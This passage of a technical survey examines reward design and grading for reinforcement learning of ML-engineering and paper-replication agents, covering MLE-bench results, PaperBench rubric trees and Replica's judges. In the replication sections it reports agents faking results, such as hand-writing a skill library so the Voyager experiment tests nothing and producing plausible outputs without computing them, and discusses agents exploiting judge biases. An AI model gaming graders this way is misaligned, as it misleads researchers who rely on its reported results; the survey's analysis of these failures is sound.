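The clip function keeps each factor between 0 and 1. Suppose four of the eight programs earn 0.8 and the other four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.4, so the priority is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A state where all eight programs earn the same has a priority of zero. The chance of choosing a state is proportional to $\exp(P(x)/\tau)$, reduced for states used in the last ten steps. The temperature $\tau$ starts at 1, which makes the choice nearly random, and falls to 0.1 as the pool fills up. At 0.1, the state in the example is 11 times as likely to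 be chosen as one with zero priority.

The reward combines the share of human entrants that the solution beats, $s$, with its improvement over the previous solution's share, $s_p$:

$$R = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s-s_p}{1-s_p}\right)$$

A program that moves from beating 60% of entrants to beating 80% earns 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. An invalid submission earns nothing. The improvement term seems important. In shorter runs of 200 steps, training without it left the model's medal rate at 19.7%, below its starting level, while training with the weighting above gave 37.3%.

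Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 134 MLE-Dojo competitions that don't overlap with MLE-bench. Its medal rate on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite rose from 27.3% to 51.5%, averaged over three runs. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 8.6 points, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. In the same evaluation, GPT-5.2 reached 56.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 39.4%. The trained model also reached a valid submission after 3.7 steps on average instead of 18.5.

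The evidence for the individual parts of the method is weaker. Ordinary GRPO reached a medal rate of 34.8%, and supervised fine-tuning on 14,000 samples from the training attempts reached 36.4%. The rate was 45.5% without the growing pool and 42.7% without the priorities, only six to nine points below the full method, or about one standard deviation. The comparison may also have been uneven. The paper describes training as 400 steps long and says that the variants had the same budget, but its appendix lists 520 steps for the main run. If the appendix is right, the full method had 30% more training.

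### Shrinking the data

Zhou and colleagues shorten each execution without changing the number of turns. Their 60 original tasks average about 4 million data points each, and processing this data takes up most of the execution time. The team built SandMLE, a system in which language models invent new tasks with 50 to 200 data points each, because cutting down the real datasets would have changed the test sets and made the human leaderboards meaningless.

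SandMLE starts by reducing a real task to its structure. One of the originals asks for the species of animals in camera-trap photographs, and its structure is an image-classification problem with 23 classes, most of them rare. A language model moves this structure to a new setting, in this case road damage seen from a moving vehicle, and adds a difficulty, motion blur. It also invents a hidden rule that determines the correct answers:

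$$l = f(z) + \varepsilon$$

Here $l$ is the label, $z$ the features of the example and $\varepsilon$ the added noise. For the road images, the severity of the damage depends on contrast and on the proportion of pixels on an edge. Because of the blur, some roads with minor damage count as intact. A second model writes a program that draws the images and applies the rule. The complete task has 147 images.

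The program trains several simple methods on the data and uses their scores as medal thresholds in place of a human leaderboard. The instructions suggest, for example, a linear model for bronze and a random forest for silver. A third model writes the grader, and a fourth writes the task description. The system discards any task whose thresholds are out of order or whose gold threshold is no better than a dummy submission's score. Of 1,200 initial tasks, 912 passed, and the team set 64 of them aside for validation.

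The agent earns reward for each milestone it reaches:

| Milestone | Reward added |
|---|---|
| Uses the required reasoning format in every step | 0.1 |
| Produces a valid submission | 0.3 |
| Beats the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Reaches bronze | 0.2 |
| Reaches silver | 0.2 |
| Reaches gold | 0.1 |

Execution takes an average of 14.3 seconds on these tasks, more than 13 times faster than on the originals. Four attempts of 20 turns each therefore need at most 19 minutes of execution instead of 4.4 hours. This makes it practical to train on complete attempts by the current version of the model.

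Zhou and colleagues report that the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite was 20.3% to 66.9% higher than after supervised fine-tuning. In absolute terms, this is a difference of one or two medals:

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | SandMLE | Demonstrations, then SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 5 (22.7%) |
| 14 billion | 4 (18.2%) | 4 (18.2%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) |
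| 30 billion | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) | 6 (27.3%) |

The 66.9% increase is from three medals to five, and the 20.3% increase is from five to six. One extra medal could easily be luck, though the results point in the same direction for all three models. The number of competitions in which the model beat the median human also rose, from four to six for the two smaller models and from four to eight for the largest. Results with other harnesses and on MLE-Dojo mostly agree. The fine-tuned models are a weak comparison, however, because they learned from only 60 demonstrations from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

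The milestones seem to help. When rewarded only for format and gold, the three models won three, four and three medals, about as many as before training.

These medal rates may also be inflated by the agent's access to a scoring tool. Its instructions, which use an MLE-bench competition as an example, tell it to grade its submission with the tool and keep refining until the score is good enough. The tool appears to use the hidden test labels, which would give the agent information that MLE-bench normally withholds. The trained and untrained models had the same tool, so this affects the absolute rates more than the differences between the models, but some of the gain from training could come from better use of the tool.

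### What each remedy gives up

Duration weighting keeps the real data and the complete program, but saves no execution time. It removes an unintended advantage for fast programs but doesn't penalize long running times. If one program takes 1,000 seconds to reach a score that another reaches in 10, the update favors neither, although a researcher with a limited budget would prefer the faster one.

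Training on single steps saves the most turns, but the agent gets credit only for the immediate result of each step. Under the *ML-Agent* reward, looking through the data for mislabeled examples earns nothing, even if it leads to the best edit of the attempt. Rewriting a program to make a better method possible earns a negative reward if accuracy drops at first. *ML-Agent* justifies its fixed pool of states by arguing that the states an agent reaches change little once it can work properly in the environment. This is less likely to hold for an agent that becomes much better than the GPT-4o-mini agent that supplied the pool.

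Reusing the agent's own states deals with that problem but doesn't account for delayed benefits, because each action still earns its reward immediately. The states also come from somewhat earlier versions of the model. Every execution is still slow because it uses real datasets, which is why Cai and colleagues needed the 80 extra GPUs.

With small synthetic tasks, a preparatory step can earn credit if the whole attempt ends well, but the tasks are less realistic. The instructions specify a test set about a fifth the size of the training set, which leaves roughly 8 to 33 test examples. In a classification task, a single prediction can therefore change accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points, enough to move an attempt from one medal to another by chance. Methods that need a lot of data, such as training a large neural network, can show little benefit on 150 examples. Zhou and colleagues also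 stop each execution after 90 seconds in training and exclude attempts that run over, while the final test allows four hours. The agent therefore gets no practice at deciding when a long training run is worth the time.

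## How do scores from different competitions become one reward?

A model that trains on many competitions needs rewards on a common scale, because competitions use different metrics. One may measure accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Another may use log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions and has no upper limit, and lower is better. A third may measure the average error of predicted house prices, which can run into the tens of thousands of dollars. Yang and colleagues could use the grader's score as the reward because they trained a separate model on each competition.

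A simple conversion places each score on a scale from 0 for the worst on the leaderboard to 1 for the best. If the worst score is extreme, quite different scores can earn nearly the same reward. On a leaderboard with log losses from 0 to 30, a program with a loss of 0.30 earns 0.99, and one with twice that loss earns 0.98. Cai and colleagues avoid this by rewarding a program for the share of human entrants it beats, but that requires a leaderboard, which tasks generated from plain datasets don't have.

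*Frontis-MA1* describes a method that doesn't depend on a leaderboard. The team used tasks from its OpenMLE-Gym collection to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 35-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues also used.

### Four operations

Frontis-MA1 doesn't manage a whole attempt by itself. A harness stores the programs written so far for a competition, picks which to work on, and asks the model for one of four operations:

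- Draft: write a complete solution from the task description.
- Improve: revise an earlier program, given its code and output.
- Debug: repair a program that failed.
- Crossover: combine two earlier programs into a new one.

In one search on the leaf-classification competition, two early debugging steps produced a working program for the numerical features and another for the images. The better program had a log loss of 0.237. Two crossovers combined image and numerical features and lowered the loss to 0.083. An improve step then replaced the image network with a stronger one, which lowered the loss to 0.030.

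Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on 26,259 examples of these operations, including 17,245 complete first solutions. A larger model, GLM-4.7, wrote nearly all of the examples. The team sampled many solutions for each task, ran them, and kept at most four of the best from each batch. They stopped sampling once a task had enough good examples or had used up its execution budget, so harder tasks got more tries.

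The other 9,014 examples are steps from longer searches. An improvement had to beat the program it started from, a crossover had to beat both of its parents, and the final program had to reach medal level. Another language model then read each chain of steps and kept the steps whose changes mattered to the final program, dropping those that only shortened training to fit the time limit. Drafts make up 74% of all the examples, and crossovers only 2.8% (742 examples).

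### The training loop

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model gets 16 prompts and writes 16 programs for each. Half of the prompts ask for drafts, and the rest are split about evenly among the other three operations. A judge screens the programs for cheating before they run.

The learner trains on each group of 16 as soon as that group finishes, which cuts the average round from 97.0 minutes to 50.8. Yang and colleagues found that this kind of asynchronous training favors fast programs. Here, a slow program that finishes within the time limit counts as much as a fast one in its group, so the bias could arise only between tasks, if tasks with fast programs finished more groups. In two runs the team checked, the number of training steps on each task stayed within two of the median.

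Every operation except drafting starts from an earlier program. The harness scores each candidate by adding three terms, each scaled from 0 to 1: the program's own reward, the variance of its descendants' rewards, and a term that falls as the program is used more. Suppose the best program on a task has also been used most often, and all its descendants earned the same reward. It scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The weakest eligible program, if the harness hasn't used it yet, scores 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, where 0.5 is the default for a program without descendants. The harness picks programs in proportion to these scores, so it would choose the unused program more often.

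### Score ranges that move with the model

To compute the reward, the team reverses the sign of any metric where lower is better, which gives a score $z$ that should always go up. The reward is the position of $z$ between a floor $W$ and a ceiling $B$:

$$r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{z - W}{B - W},\; 0,\; 1\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ can bend the scale, and the examples here use 1. The bounds come from the scores that the model's own programs have reached on the task, including the current group. The ceiling is the best score, $x_{(1)}$. The floor lies a little below the 16th best, $x_{(16)}$:

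$$W = x_{(16)} - 0.25\,\left(x_{(1)} - x_{(16)}\right)$$

If the best accuracy so far is 0.90 and the 16th best is 0.82, the gap is 0.08 and the floor is 0.80. A program with an accuracy of 0.85 then earns 0.5, and one with 0.90 earns 1.0. With fixed bounds of 0.5 and 1.0, they would earn 0.7 and 0.8. The same arithmetic works for any metric, as these made-up scores show:

| Metric | Best so far | 16th best | Floor (earns 0) | Score that earns 0.5 |
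|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Log loss | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Error in dollars | 20,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |

When the task has a known theoretical or leaderboard limit, the range can't extend past it. With fewer than 16 scores, the lowest one takes the place of the 16th best.

The same program earns less as the model improves. If the best accuracy rises to 0.94 and the 16th best to 0.90, the floor rises to 0.89. The program with 0.90 now earns 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the one with 0.85 earns nothing. A reward of 1.0 means that a program matches the best this model has done on the task, which may still be poor by human standards. Because the bounds move, these rewards can't show progress over time, so the team logs a separate reward with fixed bounds.

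### Rewarding the best attempt

To turn these rewards into updates, Frontis-MA1 replaces GRPO's advantage with an entropic advantage, which compares the exponential of each reward with the average exponential of the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\beta r_j}} - 1$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the best ones. For four attempts with rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and $\beta$ = 4, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 7.4 and 1. For the best attempt, the other three average 5.26, so its advantage is 54.6/5.26 − 1, or about 9.4. For each middle attempt, the others average 21.0, so its advantage is 7.4/21.0 − 1, or about −0.65. The worst attempt gets −0.96. GRPO would give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which neither encourage nor discourage the middle attempts, whereas the entropic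 advantage makes them less likely.

The formula comes from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which describes a way to keep training a model while it searches for a solution. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes the quantity that this training increases, for a given starting point, as

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

The formula's value approaches the average reward as $\beta$ approaches zero and the maximum as $\beta$ grows. For the four rewards above, the average is 0.5, the maximum is 1.0, and the formula gives 0.72 when $\beta$ is 4.

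According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a $\beta$ that is too large makes early training unstable, while one that is too small makes the advantages vanish later, when improvements get smaller. Frontis-MA1 therefore sets $\beta$ separately for each group. It divides each exponential by the group's total to get a set of weights, then searches for the $\beta$ at which their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights is $\log 2$. Spreading all the weight evenly over half of the attempts would produce the same divergence. In the example, this gives a $\beta$ of about 4.2 and advantages of 10.4, −0.67, −0.67 and −0.96.

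Training on something closer to the maximum score than the average suits a search that may call the model hundreds of times but submits only one program. Suppose one model always writes programs that score 0.5, while another writes a program that scores 1.0 one time in ten and otherwise fails. The reliable model has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1, so training on the average would favor it. But the erratic model has an 88% chance of writing the better program at least once in 20 tries, and an objective closer to the maximum would favor that model. The harness benefits only if it can identify the best program, which it does by checking programs on validation data.

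### Do the moving bounds still matter?

When $\beta$ adjusts to the group, the entropic advantage, like GRPO's, doesn't depend on the level or scale of the rewards. So changing the bounds doesn't affect the update if every program in the group runs and scores within them. The bounds can matter when some programs crash, because they determine how large the gaps between the working programs' rewards are compared with the gap between those rewards and the reward for a crash.

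Suppose a group has accuracies of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85, and a fourth program that crashes and earns 0. The fixed bounds are 0.5 and 1.0, and the moving bounds are 0.80 and 0.90:

| | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.85 (each) | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward* | | | |
| Fixed bounds | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Moving bounds | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *GRPO advantage* | | | |
| Fixed bounds | 0.78 | 0.47 | −1.72 |
| Moving bounds | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
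| *Entropic advantage, β = 4* | | | |
| Fixed bounds | 1.17 | 0.18 | −0.95 |
| Moving bounds | 9.4 | −0.65 | −0.96 |
| *Entropic advantage, adjusted β* | | | |
| Fixed bounds | 9.2 | −0.62 | −1.00 |
| Moving bounds | 10.4 | −0.67 | −0.96 |

The moving bounds change the update a great deal with GRPO or a constant $\beta$, but only a little with the adjusted $\beta$ that Frontis-MA1 uses. This is because the adjusted $\beta$ rises to about 19 under the fixed bounds, which restores most of the contrast.

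The moving bounds probably affect training mainly through the floor. After hundreds of programs on a task, the 16 best scores are likely to be close together, so only a program near the record gets any reward. When a whole group falls below the floor, all its rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. *Frontis-MA1* tests the two changes together against the team's earlier reward and finds that the best reward in each group rises faster with them, but this doesn't show how much each change contributes.

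The entropic advantage can strongly favor a program with a tiny lead, even if that lead comes from luck on a small test set. If three programs have accuracies of 0.902, 0.901 and 0.901, and a fourth crashes and receives the floor score of 0.900, the best program gets an advantage of 10.4. GRPO would give it only 1.41.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses the same formula and points out that it compares a program with the others in its group, not with the program it started from. If all 16 attempts to improve a program make it worse, the least harmful can still get a large positive advantage. Cai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving extra reward for improvement over the previous solution.

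### Medals as a fixed standard

Du and colleagues use the medal thresholds as a fixed standard, with a small adjustment for the trend. Each experiment earns:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent's code fails | −1.0 |
| No submission that the grader can score | −0.6 |
| Valid submission without a medal | −0.4 + trend |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 + trend |
| Gold | 2.0 + trend |

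The trend is 0.2 if the score improved since the last valid submission, −0.2 if it fell, and 0 otherwise. The reward itself serves as the advantage, so the method doesn't need a group of attempts to compare. A single experiment can update the model, even if every attempt at that competition wins gold. This also helped reduce the share of time the learner spent waiting for results, from 87.6% with GRPO to 39.3%.

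One drawback is that an agent gets a reward of −0.2 for each experiment that improves its score but leaves it below bronze. Training therefore makes the decisions behind those improvements less likely, though less so than decisions that lower the score. The trend term still seems useful, since the medal rate was 72.7% with it and 66.7% without it, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors.

### How much came from training and how much from search?

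The Frontis-MA1 team tested its model on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, with three runs of each setup, or 66 outcomes. Each competition had a limit of 12 hours on a consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, with half of its memory available. The ranges are standard deviations between runs:

| Model | Search harness | Medals | Medal rate | Human entrants beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training | OpenMLE-Evo | 26 of 66 | 39.39% ± 5.67 | 58% |
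| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo | 40 of 66 | 60.61% ± 7.73 | 76% |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 47 of 66 | 71.21% ± 8.57 | 81% |

The first two rows use the same harness, so the 21.2-point gain comes from training. The gain is about three times its standard error. The same training also raised an older 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 34.85% to 53.03%, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

The training gain comes from both imitation and reinforcement learning, and the published medal rates don't separate the two. Du and colleagues, who started from the same base model, got about 70% of their gain from imitation. If the split were similar here, reinforcement learning would account for six or seven points. The trained model may have surpassed GLM-4.7, which wrote most of the examples and reached 51.52% in the same harness, but the difference is only a little larger than its standard error.

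Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the harness, since Frontis-MA1 was trained on the same four operations that OpenMLE-Evo uses and the base model wasn't. Du and colleagues tested this by running their model in Claude Code, where most of the gain remained. FrontisAI's *Frontis MA1 35B*, the page accompanying the model's weights, cautions that the scores describe the model and harness together.

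The remaining 10.6 points come from a stronger harness, OpenMLE-Evo-Max, with the model unchanged, and FrontisAI warns against reading them as an improvement in the model. The harness searches in parallel on several GPUs, with the same total computing time. It also gives the model general advice that the team distilled from public competition material, excluding anything related to MLE-bench. Part of the gain may therefore come from human knowledge rather than search.

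The 10.6-point gain is only about 1.3 times its standard error, but the stronger harness also helped the other three models tested with it. The trained 30-billion-parameter model gained 13.6 points, MiniMax M3 gained 6.1 and GLM-5.2 gained 4.5. The models trained on the four operations gained the most, so this training might make a model better at using extra search. Testing this directly would require running the untrained Qwen model with the stronger harness, and the team doesn't report that result.

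The harness's design also affects results. The standard harness, OpenMLE-Evo, is based on AIRA-Evo, which chooses programs mainly by score and gives the model a long history of past attempts. OpenMLE-Evo also takes into account how much a program improved on its parent and how unusual its method is, and it shows the model only the most relevant attempts. Frontis-MA1's medal rate was 53.03% with AIRA-Evo and 60.61% with OpenMLE-Evo, which used 42% fewer tokens.

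### Comparison with frontier models

The team also tested leading models from July 2026 and earlier in general-purpose coding harnesses:

| Model | Harness | Medal rate | Human entrants beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.73% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 72.73% | 86% |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.21% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 68.18% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 63.64% | 82% |
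| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 63.64% | 75% |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.61% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 59.09% | 77% |

Frontis-MA1 with the stronger search won medals in an average of 15.7 competitions, compared with 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for GPT-5.5. These differences are too small to rank the systems, especially because the team ran the models in general-purpose harnesses only once. Frontis-MA1 compares less favorably on the share of human entrants beaten, where it is well behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and about level with Claude Opus 4.8.

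The other models also lacked the specialized harness. When the team moved four of them from general-purpose harnesses to OpenMLE-Evo, their medal rates rose by three to eight points. In that harness, without the additions in Max, Kimi K2.6 reached 66.67%, Grok-4.5 65.15% and GLM-5.2 62.12%, all slightly above Frontis-MA1's 60.61%. Training therefore brought a 35-billion-parameter model, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, close to several strong general models on these competitions. The team didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 in either version of OpenMLE-Evo, so the near tie at the top is between a small model with specialized training and search and frontier models without either.

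## How can a paper replication be graded reliably enough to train on?

A program can score a competition submission against hidden labels, but a published paper has no such labels. Comparing the agent's numbers or figures with the published ones is an unreliable substitute, because a sound replication can fail to match them and a fake one can succeed.

### Why a matching figure proves little

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) calls replication underspecified by definition, because a paper is a compressed account of the work behind it. An agent has to guess the settings the paper leaves out, and a reasonable guess can still change the results.

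The original experiment may also have needed far more compute than a training environment can supply. The agent has to run a smaller version, with a smaller model, fewer training steps or fewer repetitions. The results will differ from the paper's even if the agent does good work, so a program that checked for a close match would reject them.

The same program would accept a figure that no experiment produced. One task used by Falck and colleagues comes from the paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring a game. The experiment behind the figure tests whether those skills help with tasks Voyager hasn't seen. In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the skill library by hand, including skills that solve the target tasks, so the experiment no longer tested learning. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 physics replications, reports that some agents produced plausible-looking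 outputs without computing them.

A grader for replications therefore has to look at how the agent got its result, which in practice means using a judge.

### PaperBench and its rubric trees

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues), a benchmark that OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets the paper and a list of clarifications from the paper's authors, and must write all the code from scratch. It may browse the web but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A program searches the logs for banned web addresses, and people review what it finds. In 646 attempts, the team found ten violations and set those scores to zero.

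Each submission must include a script, reproduce.sh, that runs the experiments. After the attempt, the team copies the submission to a fresh machine with one GPU and runs the script there. This separates results that the code produces from results the agent merely saved in a file. The scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that agents ran few of the experiments at close to full scale.

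The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top node states that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and the branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements. The judge only marks the criteria at the ends of the branches, called leaves, and gives each one a pass or a fail. There are three kinds of leaves:

- Code development: the source code appears to implement something correctly.
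- Execution: the script actually ran it.
- Result match: the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Every node has a weight for its importance relative to its neighbors. The score of a parent node is the weighted average of its children's scores:

$$S_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, S_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here is a made-up rubric with three branches. The last one is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much it matters:

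| Branch | Weight | Leaves, with weight and verdict | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 1 | data preparation (1, pass); network (2, pass); training objective (1, fail) | 3/4 = 75% |
| Main experiment | 2 | code written (1, pass); code ran (1, pass); result matches (2, fail) | 2/4 = 50% |
| Ablation | 1 | code written (1, pass); code ran (1, fail); result matches (2, fail) | 1/4 = 25% |

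The final score is (1 × 75 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 25) / 4 = 50%. Partial credit distinguishes between attempts that would all fail a strict test, but the agent in this example got half the marks without reproducing any results.

The real trees are much bigger. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, and the smallest has 69 while the largest has 1,963. Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. They kept dividing requirements until an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. Each rubric took many tens of hours, spread over several weeks. Starace and colleagues also tried having language models write the rubrics, but the models of the time couldn't do it reliably.

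### How accurate is the PaperBench judge?

Grading one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so a language model, o3-mini, does the grading instead. It grades one leaf criterion at a time, using the paper, the nearby criteria and the most relevant files.

To validate the judge, the team compared its verdicts with human grades for attempts at five papers. The judge agreed with the human graders on about 83% of leaves and had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. Random guessing scored 0.49. A larger model, o1, reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66.

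The judge marks one leaf in six wrongly, but many of these errors should cancel out in the total score. If they were independent, the score on a rubric with 100 equally weighted leaves would have a random error of about four percentage points. Errors with a common cause don't cancel, for example when one mistake about the method leads the judge to mark every related leaf wrongly. The validation also tested only verdicts on single leaves, whereas GRPO depends on whether the judge ranks attempts at the same paper correctly.

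The judge is least accurate on the kind of leaf from which agents get most of their credit:

| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's F1 score | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic harness | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, harness that prevents early stopping | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best of three human attempts, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

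Grading only the code needs no GPU and costs about $10 per submission, but o1's code-only scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark.

Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 24.4% in the harnesses shown in the table. On three of the papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. These scores are now of historical interest, since all of the models are well over a year old. More recent results come from different benchmarks and aren't comparable with these. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent setups in October 2026 on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best setup earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). Agents could often build plausible models and run simulations, but did worst at validating the results. *PRBench* shows a similar gap between partial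 credit and full reproduction, with a best score of 34% and no complete reproductions.

PaperBench is a test, and it would be very expensive to train on. One 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400, plus $66 for grading. The training run that Falck and colleagues describe uses 80 attempts per update, so each update would cost about $37,000 at those prices. Writing rubrics by hand for hundreds of papers would take years of work.

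### Replica's smaller tasks and automatic rubrics

Falck and colleagues built Replica, a collection of tasks published in August 2026, to avoid both problems. In each task, the agent has to replicate one figure instead of a whole paper. The 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers, and 242 are for training and 68 for testing. The training papers are about machine learning, and the test papers apply it to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

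To create each task, a language model finds a results figure, marks its borders and removes it from the paper, and people then check the task. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the caption, internet access and one-seventh of an H200 GPU for 60 minutes. It must hand in a figure and a write-up, and save its work in stages so that the judge can see how the work developed. Under the instructions, an agent that can't fit the full experiment into the hour should run the most faithful smaller version, but it will lose marks if it shrinks an experiment that would have fit.

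Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task. It doesn't see the original figure, which is meant to keep it from rewarding details such as axis ranges, and the agent never sees the rubric. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, and the average is the reward:

1. how closely the new figure resembles the original
2. how well the results support the paper's claim
3. whether the experiment really implements and tests what the paper describes
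4. whether the agent made good use of its time and computing
5. whether it followed the instructions and did not cheat

An attempt with a perfect-looking figure and nothing behind it should therefore get about 0.2.

One published rubric covers a figure from a 2002 paper by Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber on LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences. The paper claims that adding connections called peepholes lets the network learn precise timing from less data. On the third dimension, an agent that trains only one version of the network gets 0, one that trains both but leaves out some of the peepholes gets 0.5, and one that makes a proper comparison over several time intervals gets 1. The rubric also allows high marks on the second dimension even if the smaller experiment doesn't fully show the effect, as long as it makes the comparison and the agent clearly explains the difference. This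 matters in training because a reward for agreement alone would teach the agent to report the published result whether or not its experiment supported it.

Replica's judge is a coding agent that runs on GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's code, the complete record of the attempt and the original figure, and it can rerun the code, whereas the PaperBench judge only reads files and the script's output. But an experiment can take most of an hour, so Replica's judge often has time to repeat only part of it.

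### Does the judge agree with people?

Falck and colleagues asked 19 researchers who had PhDs or were working toward them to rank sets of six attempts at the same figure from best to worst. In each set, four attempts came from different stages of training, and the other two came from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The team also tested a simpler judge that used the same model with one general prompt for all tasks, similar to the human raters' instructions.

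They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If the rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Six attempts make 15 pairs, so it is easy to translate the average results into pairs:

| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order, out of 15 |
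|---|---|---|
| Two draws of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 12.5 |
| Two draws of the simpler judge | 0.46 | 11.0 |
| Two people | 0.30 | 9.8 |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 8.9 |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 8.6 |
| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 7.5 |

The rubric judge is clearly more consistent than the simpler one, but it agrees only weakly with people, and its lead over the simpler judge on agreement with people is a third of a pair. When the two judges ranked a pair in opposite orders and neither considered it nearly tied, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.109).

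The choice of tasks makes these numbers hard to generalize. The team started with 131 training tasks that a person with a general background in machine learning could assess, and kept those where both judges gave the six attempts widely spread scores. From these they took the ten tasks, each from a different paper, on which the judges disagreed most. This is a sensible way to find out which judge is closer to human opinion, because tasks on which the judges agree don't help answer that. But 0.19 is not an estimate of how well the judge does on a typical task. The typical figure is probably higher, since at least one judge is likely to be wrong when the two disagree this much, but the team didn't measure it.

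The human raters are also an imperfect standard, since their agreement with one another was only 0.30. But if they and the judge were scoring the same qualities and differed only through random error, the τ between them should be roughly $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.30} \approx 0.44$. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for τ.) The observed τ was well below that, at 0.19, so on these ten tasks the judge seems to be scoring somewhat different qualities from the raters.

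A second study had more encouraging results, but it tested only large differences in score. It used cases where the judge scored an attempt by Faraday, the model trained on Replica, at least 0.2 higher than attempts by both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. People who didn't know which model had made each attempt put Faraday's first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with 33% expected by chance. The judge is therefore fairly reliable when scores differ this much, but training also uses many smaller differences.

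### How a consistent judge can be wrong

We can model a judge's score for an attempt as the sum of the attempt's real quality, a bias that is the same every time the judge grades it, and noise that changes each time. Two scores for the same attempt can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they share the same bias.

A judge's bias harms GRPO training when it favors some attempts at a task over others. A bias that adds the same amount to every attempt does no harm, because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. Suppose one attempt deserves 0.60 and another 0.55, but the judge tends to add 0.1 for a long write-up, and only the second attempt has one. The second attempt then scores 0.65 each time it is graded, and training makes long write-ups more likely. Over many updates, even a small preference could have a large effect, and agents may learn to exploit it.

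The rubric is one possible source of shared error in Replica, because Claude Opus 4.7 has to work out from the text what the missing figure contains. In the LSTM rubric, it infers from other figures that there should be a curve for each type of network, and calls a logarithmic scale plausible. If such a guess is wrong, every draw of the judge starts from the same mistaken criterion, although the judge can see the original figure and might notice the error. The choice of models is another possible source, because GPT-5.5 both wrote and graded Faraday's code in the later stages of training and could overlook the same mistakes in both roles.

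The rubrics are also written on the assumption that the paper is right. Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers so that people could rate the attempts more easily, and they note that this has also largely kept out results that don't replicate. They estimate that three major conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, but some of those results won't replicate, and the judge would need to recognize when an agent is honestly reporting a failed replication.

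### Averaging three scores

Noise is easier to reduce than bias. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance of the scores that comes from real differences between attempts (including any bias), and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance from noise in one draw. If the judge scores every attempt $m$ times and the reward is the average, the share of the variation that is noise is

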